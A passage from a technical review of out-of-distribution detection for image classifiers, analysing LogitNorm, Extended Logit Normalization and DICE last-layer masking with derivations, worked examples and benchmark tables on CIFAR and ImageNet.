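With ten classes and τ = 1, the bound is 0.797. With τ = 0.04, which Wei and colleagues use for CIFAR-10, it is about 2 × 10⁻²¹, effectively zero.

With more than two classes, no network can reach this bound, because a vector with every entry at 1/τ or −1/τ is longer than 1/τ. The exact limit comes from the difference between the top logit and the average of the others. That difference is the dot product of f with a vector that has a 1 for the top class and −1/(C−1) for every other class. The length of that vector is √(C/(C−1)), and a dot product cannot exceed the product of the two lengths. For logits of norm r, the difference is therefore at most

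$$r\sqrt{\frac{C}{C-1}}$$

with equality when the other logits are all equal. Because the exponential function is convex, equal values for the other logits also give the top class its highest probability for a given difference. So

$$\text{MSP} \;\le\; \frac{1}{1+(C-1)\,e^{-r\sqrt{C/(C-1)}}}$$

During training r is 1/τ, which gives these limits for ten classes:

| τ | Bound of Wei and colleagues | Lowest loss a network can reach | Highest probability |
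|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.797 | 1.420 | 24% |
| 0.5 | 0.153 | 0.739 | 48% |
| 0.1 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.0002 | 99.98% |
| 0.04 | 2 × 10⁻²¹ | 3 × 10⁻¹¹ | nearly 100% |

Wei and colleagues say that a high bound can make optimization difficult. The bound can't be the whole reason, since adding a constant to a loss raises the bound without changing any gradient. A better explanation is that at τ = 1 the softmax is so flat that an image well inside the correct class still produces almost as large a gradient as a misclassified one. At τ = 0.04 that gradient nearly vanishes, so training can concentrate on images at or beyond the class boundaries.

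τ must be smaller when there are more classes. To allow a probability of 99%, the formula requires τ below 0.155 for ten classes and below 0.087 for a thousand. *CosFace* (2018), another face recognition method with normalized vectors, similarly derives that its scale, which corresponds to 1/τ, has to grow with the number of classes. Wei and colleagues searched values of τ from 0.001 to 0.05, using images of Gaussian noise as stand-in outliers. Each value required training another network, which they list as a weakness of the method.

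### Scoring with the raw logits

LogitNorm normalizes the logits only in the training loss. At test time, the MSP uses the raw logits because their norm still carries information. Two images whose logits point in the same direction have the same normalized logits, but the one whose raw logits have a larger norm gets a higher MSP.

On the LogitNorm version of the CIFAR-10 network, the average norm was 1.48 for ID images and 0.49 for SVHN, a ratio of three. Putting these norms into the limit above, with C = 10, gives

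$$\frac{1}{1+9e^{-1.48\times1.054}} \approx 0.35 \qquad\qquad \frac{1}{1+9e^{-0.49\times1.054}} \approx 0.16$$

An OOD image of average norm therefore cannot have a confidence above 0.16, whatever the direction of its logit vector, and the minimum with ten classes is 0.10. The norms from ordinary training, 12.80 and 10.91, impose no useful limit, since both allow a confidence of 0.9999 or higher.

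The ID photograph that Wei and colleagues use to illustrate LogitNorm is not typical. Its confidence of 0.66 requires a norm of at least 2.7, nearly twice the ID average.

Regmi and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with normalized features. Its mean FPR95 was 19.7% when they scored it without normalization and 48.66% when they scored it with normalization. Their network normalizes features instead of logits, but it is also easy to leave normalization on during scoring by mistake with LogitNorm, for instance by building the division into the network's last layer. The predicted labels would stay the same, so checking classification accuracy would not reveal the mistake.

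### Results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

Wei and colleagues trained WRN-40-2 with each loss for 200 epochs (passes through the training set). They repeated every experiment with five random seeds and scored all the networks with the MSP. The table gives FPR95 on six OOD datasets. LSUN, iSUN and Places365 all contain photographs of scenes, and LSUN appears in both a cropped and a resized version.

| OOD data | CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | CIFAR-10, LogitNorm | CIFAR-100, cross-entropy | CIFAR-100, LogitNorm |
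|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 64.13% | 28.64% | 84.11% | 70.67% |
| SVHN | 50.33% | 8.03% | 79.09% | 45.98% |
| LSUN, cropped | 33.34% | 2.37% | 67.94% | 13.93% |
| LSUN, resized | 42.52% | 10.93% | 82.21% | 68.68% |
| iSUN | 46.56% | 12.28% | 84.50% | 71.47% |
| Places365 | 60.23% | 31.64% | 81.09% | 80.20% |
| Mean | 49.52% | 15.65% | 79.82% | 58.49% |

For CIFAR-10, the improvement is large on every out-of-distribution dataset, and mean AUROC rises from 91.55% to 96.91%. Results are similar for two other architectures. Mean FPR95 falls from 47.74% to 15.82% for a ResNet-34 and from 50.41% to 18.57% for a DenseNet.

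The mean is less informative on CIFAR-100 because the gains vary widely between datasets. Detection improves by 54 points on cropped LSUN and 33 on SVHN, but only by about 10 on average across the other four datasets, with almost no gain on Places365. A LogitNorm network trained on CIFAR-100 still classifies four out of five Places365 images as in-distribution.

The MSP is also a weak baseline for an ordinary network. On the same cross-entropy network for CIFAR-10, the energy score had a mean FPR95 of 26.82%. That figure is the more relevant comparison for someone deciding whether to retrain, and LogitNorm's 15.65% improves on it by about 11 points, compared with 34 points over the MSP. On CIFAR-100, the best score Wei and colleagues tried on the ordinary network was ODIN, at 70.71%, so the gain there is about 12 points. None of their OOD datasets was near-OOD.

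Classification accuracy barely changed in their experiments. On CIFAR-10 it went from 94.75% to 94.69% for WRN-40-2 and from 95.01% to 95.14% for the ResNet-34, and on CIFAR-100 from 75.23% to 75.12%. Other groups found small drops in accuracy. Regmi and colleagues retrained three architectures on both datasets for 100 epochs, and accuracy was lower with LogitNorm in all six cases, by 0.01 to 1.17 percentage points. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a drop from 95.06% to 94.30% for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 after 100 epochs, which is 15% more errors. After 200 epochs the gap had narrowed to 0.27 points. On CIFAR-100 it widened, from 0.91 points after 100 epochs to 1.41 after 200.

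### Penalizing the norm instead

If long logits are the problem, a simpler fix would be to add a penalty on their length, λ‖f‖, to the ordinary cross-entropy loss. Wei and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 with λ = 0.05.

| Training loss | Mean norm, ID | Mean norm, SVHN | Ratio | Mean FPR95 | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 12.80 | 10.91 | 1.17 | 49.52% | 91.55% |
| Cross-entropy with penalty | 1.90 | 1.74 | 1.09 | 57.62% | 73.27% |
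| LogitNorm | 1.48 | 0.49 | 3.02 | 15.65% | 96.91% |

The penalty shortened the logits almost as much as LogitNorm did, but detection was worse than with plain cross-entropy. It shortened both ID and OOD logits, so the ratio of their norms moved closer to 1. With larger values of λ, training sometimes failed to converge.

I think this is the most informative experiment in the paper because it shows that the original diagnosis is incomplete. Growing norms make a network overconfident, but reducing them is not enough to make it a good detector. LogitNorm succeeds because it creates a gap between ID and OOD norms, and that gap doesn't follow from the argument about cross-entropy. Regmi and colleagues found a similar gap in their own LogitNorm networks. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the mean logit norm was 1.98 for ID images and 0.80 for OOD images, a ratio of about 2.5, compared with 1.25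 after ordinary training.

### Confidence values need recalibrating

Short logits make the network's confidence far too low. Expected calibration error sorts predictions into bins by confidence (15 in these experiments) and averages the difference between confidence and accuracy over the bins. On CIFAR-10, Wei and colleagues measured an error of 3.20% for the cross-entropy network and 66.95% for the LogitNorm network. The LogitNorm network is right almost 95% of the time, so if it is underconfident in every bin, its average confidence is about 28%, which is its accuracy minus the calibration error. This is consistent with the limit of 0.35 at the average ID norm.

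The usual fix is temperature scaling, which divides all raw logits by one constant that the developer fits on held-out ID data. It reduced the calibration error to 0.41% for LogitNorm and 0.66% for cross-entropy. On CIFAR-100, the error fell from 70.45% to 1.67% for LogitNorm and from 11.69% to 2.18% for cross-entropy.

Any software that uses the raw confidence will therefore work incorrectly after a switch to LogitNorm. For example, a rule such as "send the image to a person if confidence is below 0.5" would flag most ordinary images. Temperature scaling fixes this by dividing every image's logits by the same number, which keeps the differences in norm. However, with more than two classes, it can change how images rank by MSP score, so a detector that uses the rescaled confidences needs a new threshold.

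### Which scores work on a LogitNorm network

A network trained with LogitNorm can be used with scores other than the MSP. Wei and colleagues tried ODIN, the energy score and GradNorm, which is computed from the gradient of a loss with respect to the network's weights. The table gives mean FPR95 over the same six OOD datasets.

| Score | CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | CIFAR-10, LogitNorm | CIFAR-100, cross-entropy | CIFAR-100, LogitNorm |
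|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 49.52% | 15.65% | 79.82% | 58.35% |
| ODIN | 40.32% | 12.95% | 70.71% | 58.13% |
| Energy | 26.82% | 19.14% | 70.87% | 65.46% |
| GradNorm | 58.98% | 17.78% | 87.01% | 61.89% |

(The MSP mean for CIFAR-100 differs slightly from the 58.49% in their results for individual datasets.)

The energy score gains least. It was the best of the four on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network and is the worst on the LogitNorm one. Even this modest gain depends on a setting that is easy to overlook. The energy score has a temperature T of its own, unrelated to τ:

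$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = T\log\sum_{c=1}^{C} e^{f_c(x)/T}$$

T is normally 1, but Wei and colleagues used 0.1 for the CIFAR-10 LogitNorm network and 0.01 for CIFAR-100, without saying how they chose these values. For logits that point exactly at one of ten classes, the energy score with T = 1 is 2.47 at the average ID norm of 1.48 and 2.32 at the average OOD norm of 0.49, while logits of zero would give 2.30. With T = 0.1, the two scores are 1.40 and 0.47. When the norm is small and T is 1, the energy score is roughly a constant plus the average logit, plus a small term that depends on the square of the norm. Small shifts in the average logit can therefore hide the difference in norm. A low T makes the score close to the largest logit, which grows in proportion to the norm.

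This may explain why Regmi and colleagues got much worse results. They call their energy score parameter-free, which suggests that they kept T at 1. They trained three architectures on CIFAR-10 and averaged FPR95 over nine OOD datasets. Each cell in the table gives the cross-entropy result first and the LogitNorm result second.

| Network | MSP | Energy | DICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 53.4% → 22.1% | 37.7% → 37.0% | 54.5% → 27.6% |
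| WRN-40-2 | 53.4% → 22.6% | 35.3% → 54.9% | 36.5% → 32.5% |
| DenseNet | 48.8% → 24.0% | 30.3% → 73.9% | 30.8% → 38.0% |

The MSP results confirm those of Wei and colleagues. With the energy score, LogitNorm makes detection far worse on two of the three networks, and on the DenseNet it also makes DICE worse.

Regmi and colleagues conclude that LogitNorm is incompatible with DICE on DenseNets. They point to the smaller, more uniform weights that LogitNorm produced in the last layer, where the average positive weight was 0.032, compared with 0.107 after ordinary training. DICE relies on a few weights standing out, so this could well hurt it. But DICE finishes by computing an energy score, and it did better than the energy score without masking on all three LogitNorm networks, by 36 points on the DenseNet. It also did better on their three CIFAR-100 networks. The energy score seems to cause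 much of the problem, and running DICE with a lower T would be a simple way to test this.

Normalizing the features, as T2FNorm does, largely avoids the problem. Averaged over the three architectures, its FPR95 on CIFAR-10 was 21.0% with the MSP, 20.1% with the energy score and 23.2% with DICE. For a classifier already trained with LogitNorm, the MSP is the safe choice. ODIN may do slightly better, but it needs a backward pass.

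### Extended Logit Normalization

Ding and colleagues argue that the features cause the problem with other scores. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and computed the singular values of its feature covariance matrix, which measure how much the features vary in each direction. With LogitNorm, the smaller values approached zero, so the features had collapsed into a few dominant directions. In a second network, with only two features that they could plot directly, SVHN images lay close to the origin and CIFAR-10 images lay farther out.

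The clustering near the origin is less of a defect than they suggest, because the MSP depends on OOD images having short vectors. The loss of directions is more serious for scores that use the features. *Don't Collapse Your Features* found that a loss forcing each class into a tight cluster harmed detection, but it also cites work in which normalization caused early collapse and improved detection. Ding and colleagues did not test a Mahalanobis score on LogitNorm features. Kamoi and Kobayashi found that this score relies mostly on low-variance directions, which are the ones that collapse, so it might well do badly.

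Their remedy, ELogitNorm, divides the logits by the average distance from the features to the boundaries of the predicted class instead of by τ‖f‖. A boundary between two classes is the set of features for which their logits are equal. If c is the predicted class and w_c its column of last-layer weights, the divisor is

$$D(x) = \frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{i\neq c}\frac{f_c(x)-f_i(x)}{\lVert w_c-w_i\rVert}$$

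Suppose the logits are (4, 1, 0) and the weight vectors of the classes all lie 2 units apart. The distances to the two boundaries are 3/2 = 1.5 and 4/2 = 2, so D = 1.75 and the scaled logits are (2.29, 0.57, 0). The top logit now exceeds the others by 1.71 and 2.29. The average of these gaps is 2, the same as the distance between the weight vectors, and the two are equal for any logits when the weight vectors are equally far apart. The spacing of the weight vectors therefore replaces 1/τ. Because the network learns this spacing, Ding and colleagues can call the method free of hyperparameters.

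Ding and colleagues' explanation of why ELogitNorm prevents collapse is less convincing than the measured singular values, which are spread more evenly with ELogitNorm. They claim that training draws the features to wherever the divisor is smallest, which for LogitNorm would be a single point, the origin. ELogitNorm's divisor is zero on a much larger set, which has 503 dimensions for a ResNet-18 with 512 features and ten classes. But LogitNorm's gradient has no component along the logits, so the loss does not pull them towards zero. The comparison of dimensions is not quite right either. Setting all ten logits to zero puts ten linear conditions on the 512 features, which leaves a set of 502 dimensions, only one fewer than for ELogitNorm. Ding and colleagues get a single point because they replace the logit norm with the feature norm, having found the two roughly proportional in trained networks.

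The table compares the three losses on a ResNet-18, using the MSP as the detection score. It gives AUROC rather than FPR because Ding and colleagues follow the OpenOOD protocol, which computes FPR with OOD as the positive class.

| Training loss | CIFAR-10, near-OOD | CIFAR-10, far-OOD | CIFAR-100, near-OOD | CIFAR-100, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 88.03% | 90.73% | 80.27% | 77.76% |
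| LogitNorm | 92.33% | 96.74% | 78.47% | 81.53% |
| ELogitNorm | 92.89% | 96.68% | 79.68% | 84.51% |

With the MSP, ELogitNorm barely improves on LogitNorm for CIFAR-10. For CIFAR-100, it is three points better on far-OOD data, but both losses do worse than ordinary cross-entropy on near-OOD data. Wei and colleagues' tests could not have shown this weakness because they used far-OOD data.

The difference is larger with other scores. Ding and colleagues report that ReAct, which clips large features, did worse on LogitNorm networks than on ordinary ones, which they attribute to the collapsed features. They also found that LogitNorm's gains were less reliable with GEN, which scores how far the softmax probabilities are from uniform, and SCALE, which rescales the features. With ELogitNorm, ReAct's far-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-10 rose from 90.42% to 96.78%, and SCALE's from 86.46% to 96.94%. All six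 scores they tried were between 96.60% and 96.94%, so the choice of score made little difference. On CIFAR-100, however, all six did worse on near-OOD data with ELogitNorm than after ordinary training, ReAct by 2.7 points. They nevertheless describe the improvement in their supplement as consistent on both near-OOD and far-OOD data.

ELogitNorm kept accuracy closer to that of cross-entropy. After 200 epochs, it reached 95.11% on CIFAR-10 and 77.37% on CIFAR-100, compared with 95.10% and 77.47% for cross-entropy. Ding and colleagues also claim better calibration, with an error of 1.8% for ELogitNorm when they divide the logits by D and 4.1% for LogitNorm when they divide by τ‖f‖. They did not apply temperature scaling, the usual fix for poor calibration, to either network, so these figures do not show which would be better calibrated after it.

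The extra computation is small. Ding and colleagues estimate that computing the distances between weight vectors adds 9–10% to the arithmetic of training a ResNet-18 on ImageNet-1K, and less than 1% on CIFAR-100. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 for 30 epochs on ImageNet-1K, so a developer with a trained network may be able to adopt this kind of loss without retraining from scratch.

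## Masking the last layer with DICE

DICE (directed sparsification) copies the network's last layer, sets most of the copy's weights to zero, and computes the energy score from the result. The original layer still makes the predictions.

DICE is based on a pattern that Sun and Li observed in a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10. They call each entry of the feature vector a unit. A unit's contribution to a class is its value times the weight that connects it to that class, so a logit is the sum of m contributions plus a constant. Only some units contribute much to the airplane logit on airplane photographs, but on house numbers many others do too, by amounts that vary widely from image to image. If units that normally contribute little are left out of the score, they cannot raise the score of an OOD image.

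### The procedure

1. Run ID images through the network and average their features, which gives one mean h̄_i for each unit.
2. Multiply every weight by the mean of its unit. The result, V_ic = w_ic h̄_i, is the average contribution of unit i to class c.
3. Find the k largest entries in the whole matrix V. Keep the weights in those positions and set all others to zero.
4. For each new input, compute the logits from the masked weights and take their energy score.

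If M is the matrix with a 1 for every weight kept and a 0 for every weight dropped, the masked logits are

$$f^{\text{DICE}}(x) = (M \odot W)^\top h(x) + b$$

where ⊙ multiplies matrices entry by entry. The constants b stay as they were. The sparsity p is the fraction of weights dropped, 1 − k/(mC). The CIFAR-10 DenseNet has 342 × 10 = 3,420 weights in its last layer, and p = 0.9 keeps 342 of them, or 34 per class on average. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, p = 0.7 keeps 614,400 of 2,048,000.

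Sun and Li define V as the average of weight times feature over the ID data. Since the weights are the same for every image, fitting DICE only requires the mean feature vector, which can be computed without labels. Each class's column of V uses the same average over images of all classes. In a data set with ten equally common classes, a unit that equals 10 on airplanes and 0 on everything else has a mean of 1, the same as a unit that equals 1 on every image.

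In code, the mask takes three lines:

```
threshold = numpy.percentile(V, 100 * p)
M = V > threshold
W_masked = W * M
```

The factor of 100 is easy to forget because `numpy.percentile` expects a value from 0 to 100, and the code printed in Sun and Li's appendix passes p directly. Passing 0.9 instead of 90 would drop fewer than 1% of the weights without raising an error.

Using the masked layer for classification too would lower ImageNet accuracy from 75.20% to 73.82%. *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) cites this loss as a drawback of DICE and introduces ASH, a rival method that zeroes features instead of weights. Keeping both layers avoids the loss but adds one matrix product. Guglielmo and Masana (2026), in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured DICE as 51% slower than the energy score on a ResNet-18. Their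 implementation probably explains the slowdown, because with 512 features and 1,000 classes the extra product takes only 512,000 multiplications per image.

### A worked example

Take a network with three units, two classes and no constants. The mean features on ID data are (2, 1, 0.5).

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, class 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.2 |
| Weights, class 2 | −0.4 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
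| Average contributions, class 1 | 2 | −0.5 | 0.1 |
| Average contributions, class 2 | −0.8 | 1.2 | 0.05 |

With k = 2, the mask keeps the contributions of 2 and 1.2, so the logit of class 1 becomes the first feature and the logit of class 2 becomes 1.2 times the second feature. We can now compare an ID input with an OOD input that strongly activates the third unit.

| Input | Logits, all weights | Energy score | Logits, masked | Energy score |
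|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID (3, 0.2, 0.3) | 2.96, −0.93 | 2.98 | 3.00, 0.24 | 3.06 |
| OOD (0.5, 0.4, 9) | 2.10, 1.18 | 2.44 | 0.50, 0.48 | 1.18 |

The third unit has small weights and usually small values, but on the OOD input its value of 9 contributes 1.8 of the top logit's 2.10. Masking removes that contribution and widens the gap between the two scores from 0.54 to 1.88.

The benefit depends on how many weights the mask removes. With k = 3, the mask would also keep the weight with the next-largest contribution, the 0.2 that connects the third unit to class 1. The scores would then be 3.12 and 2.45, a gap of only 0.67.

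### Gains over the energy score and ReAct

DICE computes an energy score after masking, so the natural baseline is the energy score without masking. Sun and Li compared the two on DenseNets trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. For the CIFAR models, they used the same six OOD datasets that Wei and colleagues used for LogitNorm. For the ImageNet model, they used plants and animals from iNaturalist, scenes from SUN and Places, and textures. The table gives mean FPR95.

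| ID data | Energy | ReAct | DICE | DICE and ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 26.55% | 26.45% | 20.83% | – |
| CIFAR-100 | 68.45% | 62.27% | 49.72% | – |
| ImageNet | 58.41% | 31.43% | 34.75% | 27.25% |

Masking lowered average FPR95 by about 6 points on CIFAR-10, 19 on CIFAR-100 and 24 on ImageNet. On ImageNet, FPR95 fell by at least 18 points for each of the four OOD datasets. Places365 was the one exception for the CIFAR networks. Its FPR95 rose from 39% to about 49% with the CIFAR-10 network and stayed at 79% with the CIFAR-100 network. By comparison, the CIFAR-100 network's FPR95 on SVHN fell from 87% to 55%.

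On ImageNet, ReAct alone does better than DICE alone. The two methods combine easily, because ReAct clips the features before they reach the last layer and DICE masks the weights of that layer. Sun and Li write that adding DICE to ReAct lowers FPR95 by 5.78 points, but their table shows a drop from 31.43% to 27.25%, which is 4.18 points. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Detecting and Learning Out-of-Distribution Data in the Open world* (2023), includes the paper as a chapter and repeats the wrong figure.

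The gain of 4.18 points comes from textures, where FPR95 falls from 47.30% with ReAct to 28.07% with both methods. The average FPR95 on the other three datasets rises slightly, from 26.14% to 26.98%, because it gets worse on SUN and Places. Adding DICE to ReAct on this network would therefore not help a user who expects scenes rather than textures.

Masking also helps the MSP. On the CIFAR-10 network, it lowered the MSP's mean FPR95 from 48.73% to 43.67%, which is still far worse than the energy score without masking.

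### The variance lemma and what it leaves out

Sun and Li explain the gains with a lemma about variance. Fix a class, sort the units by average contribution on ID data, and write σ_i² for the variance of unit i's contribution on OOD data. If the contributions are independent, dropping the t lowest-ranked units lowers the variance of the logit by exactly the sum of their variances:

$$\operatorname{Var}[f_c] - \operatorname{Var}[f_c^{\text{DICE}}] = \sum_{i=1}^{t}\sigma_i^2$$

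The proof takes one line because the variances of independent quantities add. With less variance, OOD logits should fall within the range of ID logits less often.

The lemma is correct, but it holds for any t units, including randomly chosen ones. It also applies equally to ID data, as Sun and Li acknowledge. One of their experiments shows that lower variance is not enough to improve detection. On ImageNet with p = 0.7, dropping weights at random gave a mean FPR95 of 76.28%, much worse than the 58.41% with all weights. DICE dropped the same number of weights and reached 34.75%.

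Separation depends on the gap between the mean ID and OOD logits as well as the spread around those means. Dropping 70% of the weights at random leaves, on average, 30% of the gap. If contributions are independent, it also leaves 30% of the variance, and therefore about 55% of the standard deviation. The gap shrinks more than the spread, so separation gets worse. DICE can help only if it reduces the spread while preserving the gap.

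It does preserve the gap, at least on CIFAR-100. Sun and Li measured the difference between the mean highest logit on ID data and on OOD data, averaged over the six OOD datasets:

| p | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean gap | 6.67 | 7.36 | 8.04 | 7.99 | 7.28 | 7.92 |

Every masked version has a larger gap than the original, by 9% to 21%, though the gap does not grow steadily with p.

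The lower variance may explain part of this increase. The highest of 100 independent Gaussian values with the same mean lies on average 2.5 standard deviations above that mean. An OOD image resembles none of the 100 classes, so its highest logit is largely the maximum of 100 noisy values, and reducing the noise lowers it. If the standard deviation fell by 0.5, the average highest logit would fall by about 1.25, which equals the increase in the gap from p = 0 to p = 0.9. An ID image's highest logit would fall less because it usually comes from the image's own class. This calculation is only an illustration, since real logits are not independent and have different means.

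Independence is also the weakest assumption in the lemma. Some images may raise all features together, for instance because they have high contrast. Positive and negative contributions then partly cancel, so removing only the negative ones would increase the variance of the logit. Sun and Li respond that the covariance matrix of the contributions, measured on SVHN, is mostly zeros. But a unit that rarely activates has zero covariance with every other unit, so the zeros may be due to inactive units rather than independence.

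They also extend the lemma to correlated contributions. Each dropped unit then removes its own variance plus twice its covariance with every unit ranked above it, which adds up to

$$\sum_{i=1}^{t}\Big(\sigma_i^2 + 2\sum_{j=i+1}^{m}\operatorname{Cov}(v_i,v_j)\Big)$$

with v_i as the contribution of unit i. They calculated this reduction on SVHN as a difference. The variances of the dropped units plus twice the covariances of all pairs came to 6.8, and twice the covariances among the kept units came to 2.2, so masking did reduce the variance, by 4.6. Sun and Li claim that correlations make the reduction larger than the lemma predicts. Their numbers cannot confirm this, because the 6.8 includes the variances from the lemma and they do not report those separately. The 2.2 does show that covariances among the kept units are too large to ignore.

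### Which weights do the damage

Varying p shows more clearly what masking removes. The table gives mean FPR95 for the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, and the accuracy they would have if the masked layer also made the predictions.

| p | CIFAR-10, FPR95 | CIFAR-10, accuracy | ImageNet, FPR95 | ImageNet, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.55% | 94.50% | 58.41% | 75.20% |
| 0.1 | 21.92% | 94.33% | 40.25% | 73.38% |
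| 0.3 | 21.75% | 94.35% | 34.70% | 73.57% |
| 0.5 | 21.76% | 94.35% | 34.58% | 73.80% |
| 0.7 | 21.76% | 94.35% | 34.75% | 73.82% |
| 0.9 | 21.76% | 94.38% | 40.10% | 73.36% |
| 0.99 | 57.57% | 60.81% | 75.79% | 63.28% |

(The main CIFAR-10 result, 20.83%, is an average over five runs with a standard deviation of 1.58 points, so 21.76% is consistent with it.)

Dropping only the lowest tenth of the weights gives most of the improvement, 4.6 of the 4.8 points gained on CIFAR-10 at p = 0.9 and 18 of the 24 points gained on ImageNet at p = 0.7. Features in both networks are never negative, so a contribution has the same sign as its weight. As long as at least a tenth of the weights are negative, the lowest tenth are all negative and attached to units that are often active.

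Some of the weights that DICE discards matter for classification. Removing the lowest tenth lowers ImageNet accuracy by 1.8 points, and removing the next 60% lowers it no further. The weights in the lowest tenth count as evidence against a class, and on far-OOD images that evidence seems to add more noise than information.

Comparisons with other ways of pruning point in the same direction. All of these use the energy score and p = 0.7 on ImageNet:

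| What is dropped | Mean FPR95 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 58.41% |
| Random weights | 76.28% |
| Random units | 83.91% |
| Weights with the smallest magnitude | 52.81% |
| Units with the smallest weight vectors | 90.80% |
| Weights with the lowest contribution (DICE) | 34.75% |

Pruning by magnitude, the usual way to compress a network, keeps large negative weights. It improves detection by less than 6 points, a quarter of DICE's improvement. Sun and Li attribute the difference to those negative weights, and this explanation is consistent with the effect of p.

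They also tested the CIFAR networks with only the k *lowest* contributions kept. FPR95 rose to 91.87% on CIFAR-10 and 99.70% on CIFAR-100. A score unrelated to the input would have an FPR95 of 95%, so on CIFAR-100 the detector did worse than guessing at this threshold. With only negative weights left, the units that ID images activate most strongly lower the score instead of raising it.

The same test includes rows for random contributions and for a mix of the highest and lowest contributions. Their averages match those for random weights and magnitude pruning, respectively, to two decimals on both datasets (62.12% and 24.25% on CIFAR-10). They seem to be the same experiments under different names, so they would add no evidence.

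### Conditions for masking to work

Ranking by average contribution makes sense only if a small average means a small effect. This holds for networks that apply ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, before the last layer. Their features can't be negative, so a unit with a mean near zero is close to zero on nearly all images. In a network whose features can be negative, a unit that equals +5 on half of the images and −5 on the other half also has a mean of zero. DICE would treat it as contributing nothing, even if it perfectly separates one half of the classes from the other.

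DICE also needs a few units to contribute most of each logit. If the contributions are spread evenly over many units, any mask that removes much noise also removes much of the ID signal. Sun and Li's CIFAR networks meet this condition well. On CIFAR-10, results are identical to two decimals at p = 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, so masking another 40% of the weights after the first half had no visible effect. Dropping whole units with small weight vectors left FPR95 at 26.55% on CIFAR-10 and moved it by only 0.03 points on CIFAR-100. If that test removed 90% of the units, as the sparsity chosen for CIFAR implies, then about 34 of the 342 units were enough to give nearly the same FPR95.

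Networks like these may be unusual. Guglielmo and Masana tested DICE on eight pairs of datasets and networks, with settings tuned on held-out OOD data. The table shows AUROC averaged over near-OOD and far-OOD datasets. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet, and ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches.

| ID data | Network | Negative features possible | Energy | DICE |
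|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | no | 90.00% | 82.27% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | no | 80.15% | 79.80% |
| ImageNet-200 | ResNet-18 | no | 87.51% | 87.19% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | no | 84.03% | 83.80% |
| ImageNet | EfficientNet-B0 | yes | 76.76% | 43.32% |
| ImageNet | ConvNeXt-T | yes | 69.36% | 57.78% |
| ImageNet | ConvNeXt-B | yes | 59.36% | 58.10% |
| ImageNet | ViT-B/16 | yes | 72.35% | 75.53% |

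Masking made detection worse in seven of the eight cases. Four of those seven involve networks with ReLU features, so non-negative features are not enough for masking to help. Setting p = 0 gives the energy score, so a search that included this value should have avoided the largest drops in performance, unless the tuning outliers were misleading.

On the ResNet-50, the choice of OOD data explains much of the conflict with Sun and Li's results. DICE improved AUROC on the two datasets that both groups used, from 90.63% to 92.54% on iNaturalist and from 88.70% to 92.04% on textures. AUROC fell on the two near-OOD datasets, from 72.08% to 70.13% on SSB-Hard and from 79.70% to 76.01% on NINCO. A plausible reason is that DICE discards the evidence against a class carried by negative weights. An unfamiliar animal activates many of the same units as some known animal, and that evidence may be what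 distinguishes the two.

On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, DICE did worse than the energy score on all six OOD datasets, near and far. Regmi and colleagues also found that, for ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 networks, DICE did far worse than the energy score on a ResNet-18 and no better on a DenseNet. So using a DenseNet, the architecture that favoured DICE in Sun and Li's tests, does not guarantee a gain.

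Lakkapragada, Raff and colleagues identified one cause in *Comprehensive OOD Detection Improvements* (2024). DICE ranks the whole matrix at once, so classes with generally small contributions can lose all their weights. The logit of such a class is then the same for every image. Their variant, DICE-COL, drops the same fraction of weights from each class. On CIFAR-10 it raised near-OOD AUROC from 78.34% to 84.15% and far-OOD AUROC from 84.23% to 88.38%, with almost no change on CIFAR-100, ImageNet-200 or ImageNet.

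DICE-COL recovers only part of the lost performance. The unmasked energy score averages 87.58% on near-OOD data and 91.21% on far-OOD data, based on Guglielmo and Masana's results for individual datasets on the same CIFAR-10 networks. DICE-COL is still about three points lower on both.

Networks whose features can be negative are now common. Guglielmo and Masana list ten of the most accurate ImageNet models, and eight have such features. EfficientNet's AUROC of 43.32% is the most alarming result, because it means that OOD images score higher than ID images more often than not. But negative values don't fully explain the results. EfficientNets use the SiLU activation function, whose output never falls below about −0.28, so their features are only slightly negative. The transformer's features can be strongly negative, yet DICE improved detection there.

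The transformer result is also surprising because DICE might have been expected to fail for the same reason as ASH. *CORE* (2026) reports that ASH drops to near chance on the same kind of network, because ASH assumes that most features are inactive and transformers spread activity across all of them. One difference is that ASH chooses which features to zero separately for each image, whereas DICE's mask is fixed.

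In related methods that rescale the features, some researchers replace negative values with zero before computing the scaling factor. *Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) argues that this discards whatever information the negative values carry. Replacing negative values with zero would make DICE's averages meaningful again, but it would also discard that information.

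A developer can check several of these conditions with ID data alone. Counting negative features shows whether the ranking is reliable, and counting the weights left in each column of the masked matrix shows which classes have none. A drop in accuracy after masking can indicate that p is too high. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell to 60.81% at p = 0.99. On ImageNet, however, it stayed within two points of the original at every p up to 0.9, so good accuracy after masking does not rule out the near-OOD losses on that kind of network.

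## Choosing parameters and a threshold without outlier data

Good classification accuracy after masking doesn't show that DICE's sparsity p is right, so a developer needs another way to choose it. LogitNorm's temperature τ and the extra steps of the full Mahalanobis method raise the same problem. Every detector also needs a threshold, which is easier to choose because setting it requires only held-out ID images.

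### What each paper tuned on

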